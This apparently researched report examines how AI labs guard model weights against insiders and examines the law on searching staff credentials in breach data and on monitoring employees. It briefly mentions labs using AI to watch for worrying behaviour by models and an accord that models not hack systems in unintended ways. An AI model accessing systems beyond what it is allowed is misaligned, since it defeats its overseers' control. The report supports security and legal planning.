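| 1 | Least privilege, access logs, multi-factor authentication | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware keys for sensitive actions; monitoring of every copy | Best practice in the industry, with little extra burden |
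| 3 | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, a cap on queries per login, decoys, an insider-threat programme | Formal classification of documents, divided networks, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, isolated storage, occasional tests of employees' integrity | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
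| 5 | A completely separate network except for serving customers, and supervision of everyone with access | Stricter versions of the same, probably with government help |

Most of the controls in this section begin at level 3, the first level that covers insiders.

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If the layers are independent and each failed one time in ten, two would fail together one time in 100 and four one time in 10,000. But if one administrator can switch off three of the four layers, they are not independent, and anyone using that administrator's account has to get past only one.

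The experts disagreed most about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The disagreement matters less if a lab has good interfaces, because people can then query the model without access to the weights.

### The dispute over openness at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff have argued about compartments for years. In a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the matter described warnings dating back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away convinced that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

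Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The code was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now sift through it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after that year's break-in.

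Hacktron's break-in in July 2026 supports the critics. According to Reuters, the code its researchers reached included the large repository. If each employee's access had been limited to the projects they worked on, the same break-in would have exposed much less.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the large repository contains neither the weights nor the critical details of its models. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. These statements and the employees' complaints can both be true, because the complaints go back years and concern code and documents, while the reply describes current practice and emphasises the weights. Either side may be biased, since the former staff may hold grudges and the company is preparing to sell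 shares to the public.

OpenAI's actions are probably better evidence than what either side said. According to one of Reuters' sources, in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. A company racing its rivals would hardly do that if it thought the problem was minor. The move came a month after the Hugging Face and Hacktron incidents and years after the first warnings.

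The argument against tight compartments is that they slow research. Someone who can't see another team's failed experiment may spend a month repeating it. AI research grew out of universities, where researchers discuss their work openly, and labs have kept some of that openness to attract staff and encourage ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. He was describing their priorities, which explain why the warnings had so little effect.

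Compartments can also make it harder for staff to spot dangers. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share its full model risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises the full reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest, citing a growing company's need for compartments as a reason. That may be sensible, but fewer people can now check the company's reasoning against all the facts.

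Nobody has published a good measurement of how much compartments slow research, but a rough calculation can show how the case for them depends on it. Suppose they slow a lab's research by 5 per cent, or about 18 days a year, and that a serious theft would give a rival six months of progress. If a day of the lab's own delay is as bad as a day of the rival's gain, compartments are worth having if they prevent about one theft every ten years. If they slow research by 20 per cent, they would have to prevent one about every two and a half years. Given how many break-ins became public in 2026 alone, the first condition seems easy for a leading lab to meet, but the second is much more doubtful.

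Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small trial of its main work under extreme security, including isolated networks, to learn how this would affect productivity. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more basic improvements. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years (Anthropic, 2026). In October, it reported that it had built test environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It has not published figures for the lost productivity, though these would be useful to other labs.

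A lab can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2, if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. That would spare researchers most of the inconvenience but leave the lab's methods without protection against insiders, so it makes sense to keep the methods that rivals don't yet have in a few tight compartments.

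### What labs have promised about insiders

Labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections they intend to apply as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's framework has changed the most in how it covers insiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable.

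The same version, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed ASL-3, the security standard for Anthropic's most capable models. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff whom a government controls. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic activated the standard later that month.

Anthropic said it was concerned about many people with basic training using a model to make weapons. It argued that these people were more likely to get an unrestricted model by tricking the safeguards than through a theft, and that the few employees able to steal one did not change the risk much. This is a fair argument about probabilities, but it leaves out how long the harm lasts. Anthropic can repair a safeguard that people have learned to trick, whereas if one employee published the weights, everyone would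 have an unrestricted model permanently.

The exclusion is also a reason to doubt the judgement in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that the leading labs are at roughly RAND's level 3, which covers insiders as well as criminal gangs. Anthropic may protect itself against disloyal staff better than its standard required, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains much stronger language on insiders for AI that can fully automate the work of a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A developer of such AI should be able to argue convincingly that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. The developer would probably need compartments, controls or monitoring that restrict its staff, "up to and including the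 company's CEO".

These words are in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that a careful lab that stops alone lets careless ones take the lead. Its own plan for the same stage is mainly to monitor. By 1 January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. A wider programme to harden its systems has a target of 1 July 2027. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

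An outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but only for "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The firm could therefore confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without testing whether an engineer could steal a model. Anthropic also promises outside review of some risk reports, including when a report covers a model that has passed the research-automation threshold and the public version omits important information. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, although under the policy the chief executive is among the insiders a lab should guard against.

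OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security for models that reach its highest danger category, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". This is useful because a lab's most capable models are usually unreleased. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which quotes the passage, found the details of these measures vague or missing. A model that falls just short of the category can also go without them, even if it is more dangerous than anything OpenAI has released.

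The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends about level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so under those recommendations a model that would be dangerous if stolen might not need protection from the company's own staff.

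### What governments require, and who checks

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its four layers of controls concern what models do, and none covers staff access or the theft of weights. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which companies will ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

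Each company is to have an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to check its controls. The government does not appoint an auditor, and there is no common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two executive orders that Trump signed the same day add nothing on security. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that one replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in official language and the other concerns a government website.

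California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorized copying or changes by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe any particular control, so each company decides what to promise. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

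This gives a lab a reason to promise less. If it writes that two people must approve every access to the weights, it can face a penalty when someone skips the step, but it probably can't if it only recommends that step to the industry.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, both laws and the EU's code for general-purpose AI require plans and reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. The paper suggests that companies send most of the information on insider threats to regulators in confidence. This would avoid publishing details that could help thieves, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator to read them critically.

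The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring AI companies to plan for insider threats. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The suggested measures include background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate security for the most capable models whether or not the developer has signed.

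The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it, though testing won't reveal how many employees can copy the model's files.

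## May a lab search stolen data for its staff's passwords and personal accounts?

In the United States, the UK and the EU, a lab may generally check whether its own email addresses and login passwords have leaked. Looking up its staff's personal addresses can reveal leaked accounts that a search of the lab's own domain misses, but it is harder to justify, especially in Europe.

### Five different acts

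Suppose an engineer uses one password for Gmail, a hobby forum and the lab's login page, and thieves have copied the forum's user database. The lab could do any of the following:

1. Ask a breach service which addresses at the lab's own domain appear in stolen data.
2. Compare the password on the engineer's work account with a list of leaked passwords.
3. Give the service the engineer's Gmail address and ask where it has leaked.
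4. Buy or download the forum's stolen database.
5. Type the leaked password into the engineer's Gmail account to see whether it works.

Work addresses and work passwords belong to accounts the lab provides. If the lab looks up the engineer's Gmail address, it learns about the engineer's private life, including the hobby. Buying the database puts thousands of strangers' details on the lab's computers, and trying the password means entering someone else's account.

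Infostealer records don't fit this list neatly. A record of a login to the lab's code repository concerns the lab's security even if the username is a Gmail address. But the same infected computer may have held logins for a bank and a clinic, so a lab should ask its supplier to send only the records for the lab's systems.

### Buying stolen data in the United States

The Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data* (2020) advises security teams that visit criminal markets. It has no legal force and covers only federal criminal law, so following it wouldn't protect a lab from civil suits or state prosecution.

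Most federal offences involving stolen passwords require intent to defraud someone or commit another crime, which a security team doesn't have. Reading what criminals post openly on a forum carries practically no risk of federal prosecution, even under an invented name. But using a stolen login to enter the forum can be a crime, no matter who runs the forum.

Prosecutors have not typically charged companies for trying to buy back their own data, or security firms for trying to do so with the owner's permission. The department also sees little risk for a buyer that had no reason to know that other people's data was mixed in. Once the buyer notices, it should stop reading that data, set it aside, and contact the police or the owners.

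A lab that bought a general collection of stolen logins couldn't make that argument, because it would know before paying that nearly all the data belonged to strangers. Buying it wouldn't automatically be a crime, since the lab would still lack criminal intent, but the lab might have to explain the purchase to investigators.

An employee's forum password isn't the lab's own data either. The department doesn't discuss employers searching for their staff's logins, but its reasoning about owners who give permission suggests that a lab faces less legal risk if the employee has agreed.

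Stolen data can also contain a rival's secrets, such as documents from an infected laptop at another AI company. A lab that buys these by accident commits no offence, but keeping them can be an offence if the lab knows they were stolen, means to benefit from them, and knows that this will hurt the owner. The security team should therefore stop reading as soon as it recognises such material.

A lab that pays for stolen data also risks violating US sanctions. The US has sanctioned some Russian, Iranian and North Korean individuals and organisations, and a company that pays one of them can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the seller was. Sellers on these markets hide their identities, so a lab can't reliably check whether they are sanctioned. The seller may also keep a copy of the data or put malware in the file.

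Most labs will therefore pay a company to search for them, and it matters what that company sells and to whom. In January 2020 US and European police shut down WeLeakInfo, a site that sold searches of about 12 billion stolen records, including passwords, to anyone who paid. British police later arrested some of its customers. Have I Been Pwned, by contrast, doesn't show anyone the password that belongs to an address, and the FBI and the UK's National Crime Agency have given it leaked passwords for its collection.

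### Trying the password on a personal account

Testing a leaked password on an employee's Gmail account would probably be illegal in the US, the UK and the EU.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The basic offence doesn't require intent to cause harm. The Department of Justice cites a case in which a court found that a husband violated the Act by using his wife's password to open her email without permission. In 2022 the department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. That policy covers people who test systems for flaws, so it is a poor fit for an employer that enters a staff member's account, and it doesn't prevent a civil suit.

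The Stored Communications Act separately protects messages held by an email provider. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, a federal court in New York held in 2008 that an employer had broken it. The owner of a gym business opened a former employee's Hotmail account because a work computer had saved the login. The owner found his Gmail login there, and got into a third account by guessing that he had reused a password. The business's policy that staff had no privacy on its computers didn't help, because the messages were on the email providers' servers.

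A lab might argue that it would only record whether the login worked, without opening any messages, but no US court appears to have ruled on an employer that did only that. Testing the password isn't worth the risk anyway, since the lab can assume it works and tell the engineer to change it.

That argument would be weaker in the UK, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers attempts to get into an account as well as successful entry. As originally passed, it contains no defence for people with good motives.

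German courts have punished an IT contractor whose motives were apparently good. He found a password in a company's software, used it to open the company's database, and helped to publicise the flaw. A court in Jülich fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and a higher court in Aachen upheld the conviction that November.

An employer who breaks into an employee's account may still be able to use what it finds. In *NTH Haustechnik*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 18 June 2026, a German company had used an employee's ID and password to enter the employee's eBay account. It found sales of goods that it said belonged to it, which the employee denied. They also dispute how the company came to enter the account, according to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 156*.

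The court held that EU data protection law doesn't prevent a judge from using evidence that one side obtained unlawfully, provided that clear and foreseeable national rules or case law govern its use. The ruling may let an employer use evidence from a break-in, but it doesn't make the break-in lawful. Chambers' *GDPR and Evidence Obtained by Employers* notes that the judgment gives the employer no "amnesty" from civil claims or fines.

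### Asking staff in California for their accounts

Section 980 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring or asking staff to disclose a username or password to access their personal social media. It also bars employers from asking staff to "divulge" personal social media, except in some misconduct investigations. The law defines social media broadly enough to include email and online accounts. More than two dozen other states have similar laws, though the details vary.

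A lab therefore can't ask its staff for their Gmail passwords to log in and check their accounts. Whether it can ask for a list of personal addresses is less clear. Employers routinely collect a personal address when they hire someone, and lawmakers probably didn't mean to ban that. A demand for every address and account that an employee has ever used is much closer to what the law bans. No published decision appears to settle how much a lab may ask for, and the word "request" could cover a polite invitation as well as an order.

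Instead of asking staff, the lab could search for the personal addresses already in its HR files. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which has covered employees in full since 2023, limits this. A company must tell people why it collects their information, and can't later use it for something they wouldn't reasonably expect. If an engineer gave an address to receive a job offer, it isn't clear that the lab may use it to look up the engineer's breach history.

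The Act also treats a login combined with its password as sensitive information. Employees can ask what information the lab holds about them and where it came from, so they may be able to see the search results. They can sometimes ask the lab to delete the results or limit their use, although the Act has exceptions for security.

Rules in force since January 2026 require a company to assess the risks in writing before it starts processing sensitive information. The exception for payroll and benefits doesn't cover breach searches. A company that was already running such a search has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

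Keeping the results creates another liability. If thieves steal unencrypted email addresses and passwords because a company's security was inadequate, each Californian affected can claim roughly $100 to $750 without proving a loss. About 1,200 of the imaginary lab's 3,000 staff had a password in stolen data. If all of them lived in California and thieves took a readable list that the lab had kept, the claims could total $120,000 to $900,000. The lab should record only that a check found a match.

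### Europe's legitimate interests test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who uses personal data to have one of six legal grounds. The UK has its own version. A work email address that contains a name is personal data, so a lab needs a legal ground even to search stolen data for addresses at its own domain.

Consent is a valid legal basis for the search only if staff give it freely. Employees may worry about what their manager will think if they refuse, so European regulators rarely accept consent from staff. It can work if refusing has no consequences, but that is difficult to arrange when the employer can see who refused.

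The usual alternative is legitimate interests, which lets an organisation use data without consent if it passes a three-part test. In November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published its final guidance on the test, *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR*. Under the guidance, an organisation must pass all three parts, and write down why, before it starts using the data.

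#### Is the interest legitimate?

The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and current. Protecting unreleased models from theft easily qualifies, and the GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest. But the lab has to be specific. Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, reports that the board considers "combating fraud" too vague, so "IT security" would probably be too vague as well. The lab should explain which systems a leaked login could open and how much harm that would do, because a more serious interest can justify a greater intrusion.

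#### Is the search necessary?

The lab can't rely on this ground if it could achieve the same aim just as well in a less intrusive way. This is the biggest problem with searching for everyone's personal addresses. If the aim is to stop reused passwords from opening work accounts, the lab can compare work passwords with leaked ones. This catches an exact match whichever address the password leaked with, without revealing anything about anyone's hobbies. If the lab accepts only passkeys, a reused password can't open a work account.

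Other aims are harder to achieve without the personal addresses, such as finding out whether an employee's home computer has an infostealer or whether a spy could use a leaked personal account to trick the employee. An infostealer matters most if home computers can reach the lab's systems. A lab that still allows that access has a better argument for searching, but a regulator could reasonably ask why it hadn't fixed the logins instead.

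#### Do the staff's interests outweigh the lab's?

The lab then has to weigh its interest against the effect on its staff. In the same estimate for the 3,000-person lab, 1,200 people had a password in stolen data, and 120 of them still used it at work. A full search of personal addresses would therefore expose the breach histories of about ten people for every reused password it found. Only two or three of the 120 had accounts that a password alone would open, so the search would expose roughly 500 histories for each of them.

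Staff's reasonable expectations also count. Most people would expect their employer to look after their work email address, but very few would expect it to look up the one they use for dating and banking. According to Foley & Lardner, a use of data doesn't become expected just because a privacy notice discloses it or because it is common in the industry.

The lab could strengthen its legal position by offering protections that the law doesn't require, such as an unconditional right to opt out before the search starts. Without an opt-out, an employee could still object later, and the lab would then need compelling reasons related to that person's situation. It might have such reasons for an administrator who can reach the model weights, but is unlikely to have them for someone on the sales team.

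In a 2026 digest of regulators' decisions, most organisations that relied on legitimate interests failed the balancing test, according to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*.

### Can a lab use data that thieves collected?

One passage in the new guidance could cause trouble for breach searches of every kind, because the people running them know the logins were stolen. Foley & Lardner reports that the board cites a 2026 court ruling that a company can't rely on legitimate interests to collect data from someone else if it knows, or should know, that the data was collected unlawfully.

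Read literally, this would prevent a European company from looking up its own domain on a breach service unless it had another legal ground. That result seems unlikely, because the guidance has a section on network and information security, and a ban would leave staff less safe from the thieves with no obvious benefit to them. But the summary mentions no exception for searches that protect the people in the data. Until a court considers a breach search, lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far the ruling goes.

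A lab could instead argue that it must search to comply with a legal duty, because the GDPR requires appropriate security. Regulators enforce that duty. In June 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined the genetic-testing company 23andMe £2.31 million after attackers used passwords stolen elsewhere to get into customers' accounts. The fine supports checking passwords on a company's own systems and requiring a second factor, but it doesn't show that a company must search for its staff's private addresses in stolen data. A general duty to be secure is a weak basis for such a specific intrusion.

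Comparing work passwords with a list of leaked ones is the safest choice even on the strictest reading. The downloadable list contains hashes without names or addresses, so the lab never receives a stolen record about an identifiable person. The lab does learn that a particular employee's work password is on the list, but only from its own system.

### Dating sites, clinics and debts

A breach search can reveal private facts about staff as well as their passwords, even when it covers only work email addresses. In 2015, hackers published the membership list of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and some members had signed up with work addresses. Other breaches might suggest that someone is gay, has a medical condition or belongs to a political party.

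The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sexuality, politics and religion, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that this includes facts people can infer from other data. An organisation needs a second justification to use such information, and legitimate interests doesn't qualify. One that does qualify covers facts people have clearly made public themselves, but not a membership list that a thief published.

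In July 2026 the EDPB issued draft guidance on web scraping for AI training, which covers sensitive data that companies collect by accident. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* reports that case law may help companies when the collection is incidental and small, but that there is no general exemption. By analogy, a lab might be excused for one unexpected sensitive result from a search of its own domain. It would have a much weaker excuse if it searched 3,000 personal addresses, because it could predict that some results would be sensitive.

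Debts don't get this extra protection, but they are still private. A security team may be tempted to look at them because it may see an employee with money problems as a target for bribery. Searching a loan company's stolen data for such employees would turn a password check into a background check, which the lab would have to justify separately.

The lab can reduce the problem by limiting what its staff see. The breach service could report only whether a login may open one of the lab's systems, or a program could delete the names of unrelated services before an analyst sees the data. Deletion by the lab's own program is less protective, because the lab has already received the data.

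Two further duties apply before and after the search:

- **Informing staff.** An organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must normally tell them within a month, and say where it came from. The exception for disproportionate effort wouldn't help with a lab's own staff, whom it can email. It wouldn't clearly cover the strangers in a downloaded database either. The EDPB's draft on web scraping essentially reserves that exception for archives, research and statistics, according to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026).
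- **Assessing the impact.** The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for anything likely to put people at high risk. EU regulators look for warning signs, such as combining datasets, using very personal data, or studying people who can't easily refuse, which includes employees. Two signs are usually enough, and a search of personal addresses has all three.

The assessment should describe the search, test whether the lab needs it, list the risks to staff and set out the safeguards. If a serious risk remains, the lab has to consult the regulator before searching.

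### What changes in Berlin

Germany has had an offence of handling stolen data since 2015. It covers acquiring data that someone else obtained illegally and that isn't generally available, in order to make money or harm somebody. A lab that searches for its own leaked logins intends neither. A company that sells stolen records is at greater risk of committing the offence because it makes money from them. The law exempts work done solely to fulfil lawful professional duties, but how far that protects commercial breach services seems unsettled.

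Under German employment law, an employer must also get the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system that could be used for such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. The rule probably covers a tool that lists which employees reused a password, even if the tool checks only work accounts. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

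The council's agreement doesn't make an unlawful search lawful. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that such agreements must meet the GDPR's requirements in full and that judges can check whether they do. The case concerned a company that had copied too much staff data into a new HR system, and Germany's Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee who sued €200. At that rate, 3,000 similar claims would cost €600,000.

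German law is slightly more permissive about consent. Staff consent can count as freely given if staff benefit from it, or if they and their employer want the same thing. An employee who signs up for warnings about their own stolen passwords fits these conditions well.

### What changes in London

The UK made its version of the test easier to meet in one respect. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which includes preventing crime. An organisation that relies on a listed interest doesn't need to balance it against people's rights, though it must still show that using the data is necessary.

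A lab could argue that searching stolen data for its staff's Gmail addresses prevents hacking, which is a crime. The wording arguably allows this. But the same Act gives network security as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest, which still needs the balancing test, and that example would have no purpose if every security measure counted as crime prevention. No reported court decision seems to have dealt with the point. Even if the argument succeeded, the lab would have to explain why comparing passwords wasn't enough.

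Buying the stolen data is riskier in the UK than in the US. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly obtain or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The Act provides defences for preventing crime and acting in the public interest. A breach service with careful limits could probably rely on them, but a lab that downloaded a whole database to look for 20 employees would find it harder to show that it needed everyone else's data.

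### One lab, three offices

Suppose a lab with staff in San Francisco, London and Berlin wants to know whether their personal email addresses have leaked. It could search for all of them, invite staff to enrol addresses in a search whose results the lab will see, or pay for a service that alerts only the affected employee.

| Design | San Francisco | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search everyone's personal addresses | Possible with notice and a risk assessment, but asking for lists of accounts may break section 980 | Probably fails the necessity test | Probably fails the necessity test, and needs the works council's agreement |
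| Voluntary enrolment, with results to the lab | Some risk that an invitation counts as a request under section 980 | Lawful if refusing has no consequences | Easier to justify under German consent rules, but the works council probably has a say |
| Alerts only to the employee | Very little risk | Very little risk | Very little risk, though the lab should still involve the works council |

The service that alerts only the employee needs careful design to keep the lab out of it.

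1. The lab pays for the service and sends every employee the same sign-up link.
2. The employee enters any addresses they like. The service emails a confirmation to each one, so nobody can look up someone else.
3. If an address turns up in stolen data, the service tells the employee where it leaked and what to do.
4. The lab receives nothing, or only the total number of alerts.

The Hasso Plattner Institute, a German university institute in Potsdam, has long run a free checker that works similarly. Anyone can enter an email address, but the institute sends the result only to that address.

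Even a total can reveal whom an alert concerns. If the Berlin office has eight people and the service reports one alert there, colleagues may guess whose it was. The service should combine the offices' counts and report nothing until the total is large enough to hide individuals.

Sending a vendor hashed addresses doesn't take the data outside the GDPR if the vendor works on the lab's instructions. Under the EDPB's draft guidance on anonymous data, such a vendor has to treat the data as personal whenever its client could identify the people, according to Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026). The data might not count as personal for an independent recipient that can't identify anyone. In any case, hashing protects email addresses poorly, because they are even easier to guess than passwords. It is simpler for employees to deal with the service directly, under its own terms, so that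 the lab never handles their addresses.

Alerting only the employee is more private, but it fixes fewer reused passwords. Suppose 40 per cent of staff sign up for either voluntary design. If the lab sees the results and can force a password change, it will fix about 48 of the 120 reused passwords. If only the employee gets the alert, and people respond as they did to Google's browser warnings, about 12 will change (120 × 0.4 × 0.26). But the lab can find all 120 by comparing work passwords with the leaked list, which it needs to do anyway.

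This drawback is more serious for infected home computers, which the comparison can't find. An employee who gets an alert may clean the computer and never mention it, even if it held a session token for the lab's chat. The alert could ask anyone who has used the device for work to call the security team, and the lab could promise not to punish people who call. Some still won't, so the lab also needs to block unmanaged computers from its systems.

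A lab's case for going further is strongest for the few people who can copy the weights or administer accounts, because spies have the most reason to target their personal accounts. The lab could offer to let them enrol, with the results going to a small security team. Requiring enrolment as a condition of the job is more doubtful. In Europe, an employee who must agree or lose the role hasn't consented freely, so the lab would have to pass the legitimate interests test for each such role. In California, the requirement could breach section 980. The lab could instead give these people hardware keys and managed phones, and keep their personal accounts separate from its work.

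## How far may a lab monitor its staff, and what protects whistleblowers?

A lab has far more freedom to search the accounts and devices it provides than those its staff own. In the United States, it may read almost anything on the ones it provides if it has warned staff beforehand. In Europe, the law also considers the lab's reason for reading, how much it reads, and whether a less intrusive check would be enough. In both places, a search for a thief can also expose someone who reported a danger.

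### Work accounts in the United States

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes it illegal to intercept other people's messages or to open stored ones without authorisation. Most monitoring at work falls under one of its exceptions:

- **Consent.** An employer may monitor messages if one person in the conversation has agreed. Companies usually get this agreement by having staff accept a monitoring policy, often on the login screen.
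- **Ordinary business use.** An employer may listen to calls on its own phone system for business reasons, but courts have generally required it to stop once it realises that a call is personal.
- **Providing the service.** Whoever runs a message service may read what is stored on it. In *Fraser v. Nationwide*, a federal appeals court held in 2003 that an insurer could search an agent's email on its own server.

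A lab that rents Slack doesn't run the service itself, so it is on safer ground if it also has consent.

California is stricter. Everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it, and the state constitution's right to privacy applies to private companies too. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a manager hid a camera in an office to learn who was viewing pornography there at night. The state's supreme court found that this intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked in the room by day, but ruled for the employer because it had a serious reason, kept the camera off during their working hours, and never recorded them. By that reasoning, a lab that found a recording device in a meeting room could probably point a silent camera at the spot for a few days, but it would have much more trouble defending a camera that ran for a year with sound.

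New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Under New York's law, in force since May 2022, employers must give each new employee a written notice to acknowledge and post a notice for all staff. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third offence, which are small sums for a large lab.

Federal labour law also protects workers, other than managers, who act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union. An employer may not spy on such activity or give staff the impression that it does. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed treating much intrusive monitoring as presumptively unlawful, but an acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Lab staff who jointly object to how their employer monitors or dismisses people are probably protected, because those are working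 conditions. Staff who jointly warn that a model endangers the public have a weaker claim under this law.

### Reading chat messages in Europe

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017, by eleven votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect the private life of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer. He had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for nine days. It then showed him a 45-page transcript, including intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company equipment.

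The European Convention on Human Rights binds governments, so nobody can sue a lab at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. But national judges in 46 countries, including the UK, are supposed to apply the court's six criteria when an employee challenges monitoring. For example, a German judge is supposed to apply them if an employee in a lab's Berlin office challenges software that reads every chat message for signs that someone is leaking secrets.

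1. **Notice.** The lab must normally tell staff before monitoring starts and be clear about its nature. Bărbulescu had signed a notice banning personal use, but nobody had told him that the company might read his messages. A handbook line such as "we may monitor our systems" would probably fail too. The lab should explain that software reads the content of messages, and who sees the results.
2. **Extent.** The court treats reading content as more intrusive than recording who wrote to whom, and asks how much the employer monitored, for how long, and how many people saw it. Software that reads everything all the time does badly here.
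3. **Reasons.** One Romanian court had mentioned the risk of leaked trade secrets. The European Court of Human Rights called this "theoretical", because there was no suggestion that Bărbulescu had exposed his employer to it. A lab can point to real thefts, including Linwei Ding's from Google. That supports monitoring in general, but before opening one engineer's messages the lab would want a reason that concerns that engineer.
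4. **Lighter methods.** The judge asks whether the lab could have reached its aim without reading full messages. It could often start with upload and access logs, and open messages only when those turn up something. Constant reading is probably most vulnerable on this point.
5. **Consequences.** The court considers what happened to the employee and whether the employer used the results for its declared aim. If the software flags a rude joke about the chief executive, the lab shouldn't use it to discipline the joker.
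6. **Safeguards.** These should at least prevent the employer from reading content without having warned the employee that it might. The employee also needs access to a court that can review the monitoring.

The European Court of Human Rights didn't say how much weight each of its criteria for lawful monitoring carries, so two judges could reach different results on the same facts. The court's Q&A, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), explains that employers may still monitor messages and dismiss people for private internet use. But notice alone isn't enough, because the monitoring also has to be proportionate, according to Ropes & Gray's legal commentary, *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017). Under the GDPR, the lab would usually have to pass the legitimate interests test as well.

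These rules apply even if a lab collects only records of who contacted whom. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), a company had obtained the roaming records of an employee's work phone to check whether he had been at his desk. It never saw or heard the content of his communications, and Ukraine's courts held that the records weren't his personal data. The European Court disagreed, because the records showed which country he was in and whom he had called, and it found a violation.

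Secret monitoring is sometimes lawful when an employer suspects a specific crime. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager who had found large gaps in the stock filmed the cashiers with hidden cameras. The Grand Chamber accepted this, as Clarkslegal's *Covert recording of employees* explains. The filming lasted ten days and ended once the company knew who was responsible. A lab could make a similar argument if it had just found unexplained uploads of model code, but not if it was only worried about spies in general.

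### French fines for excessive monitoring

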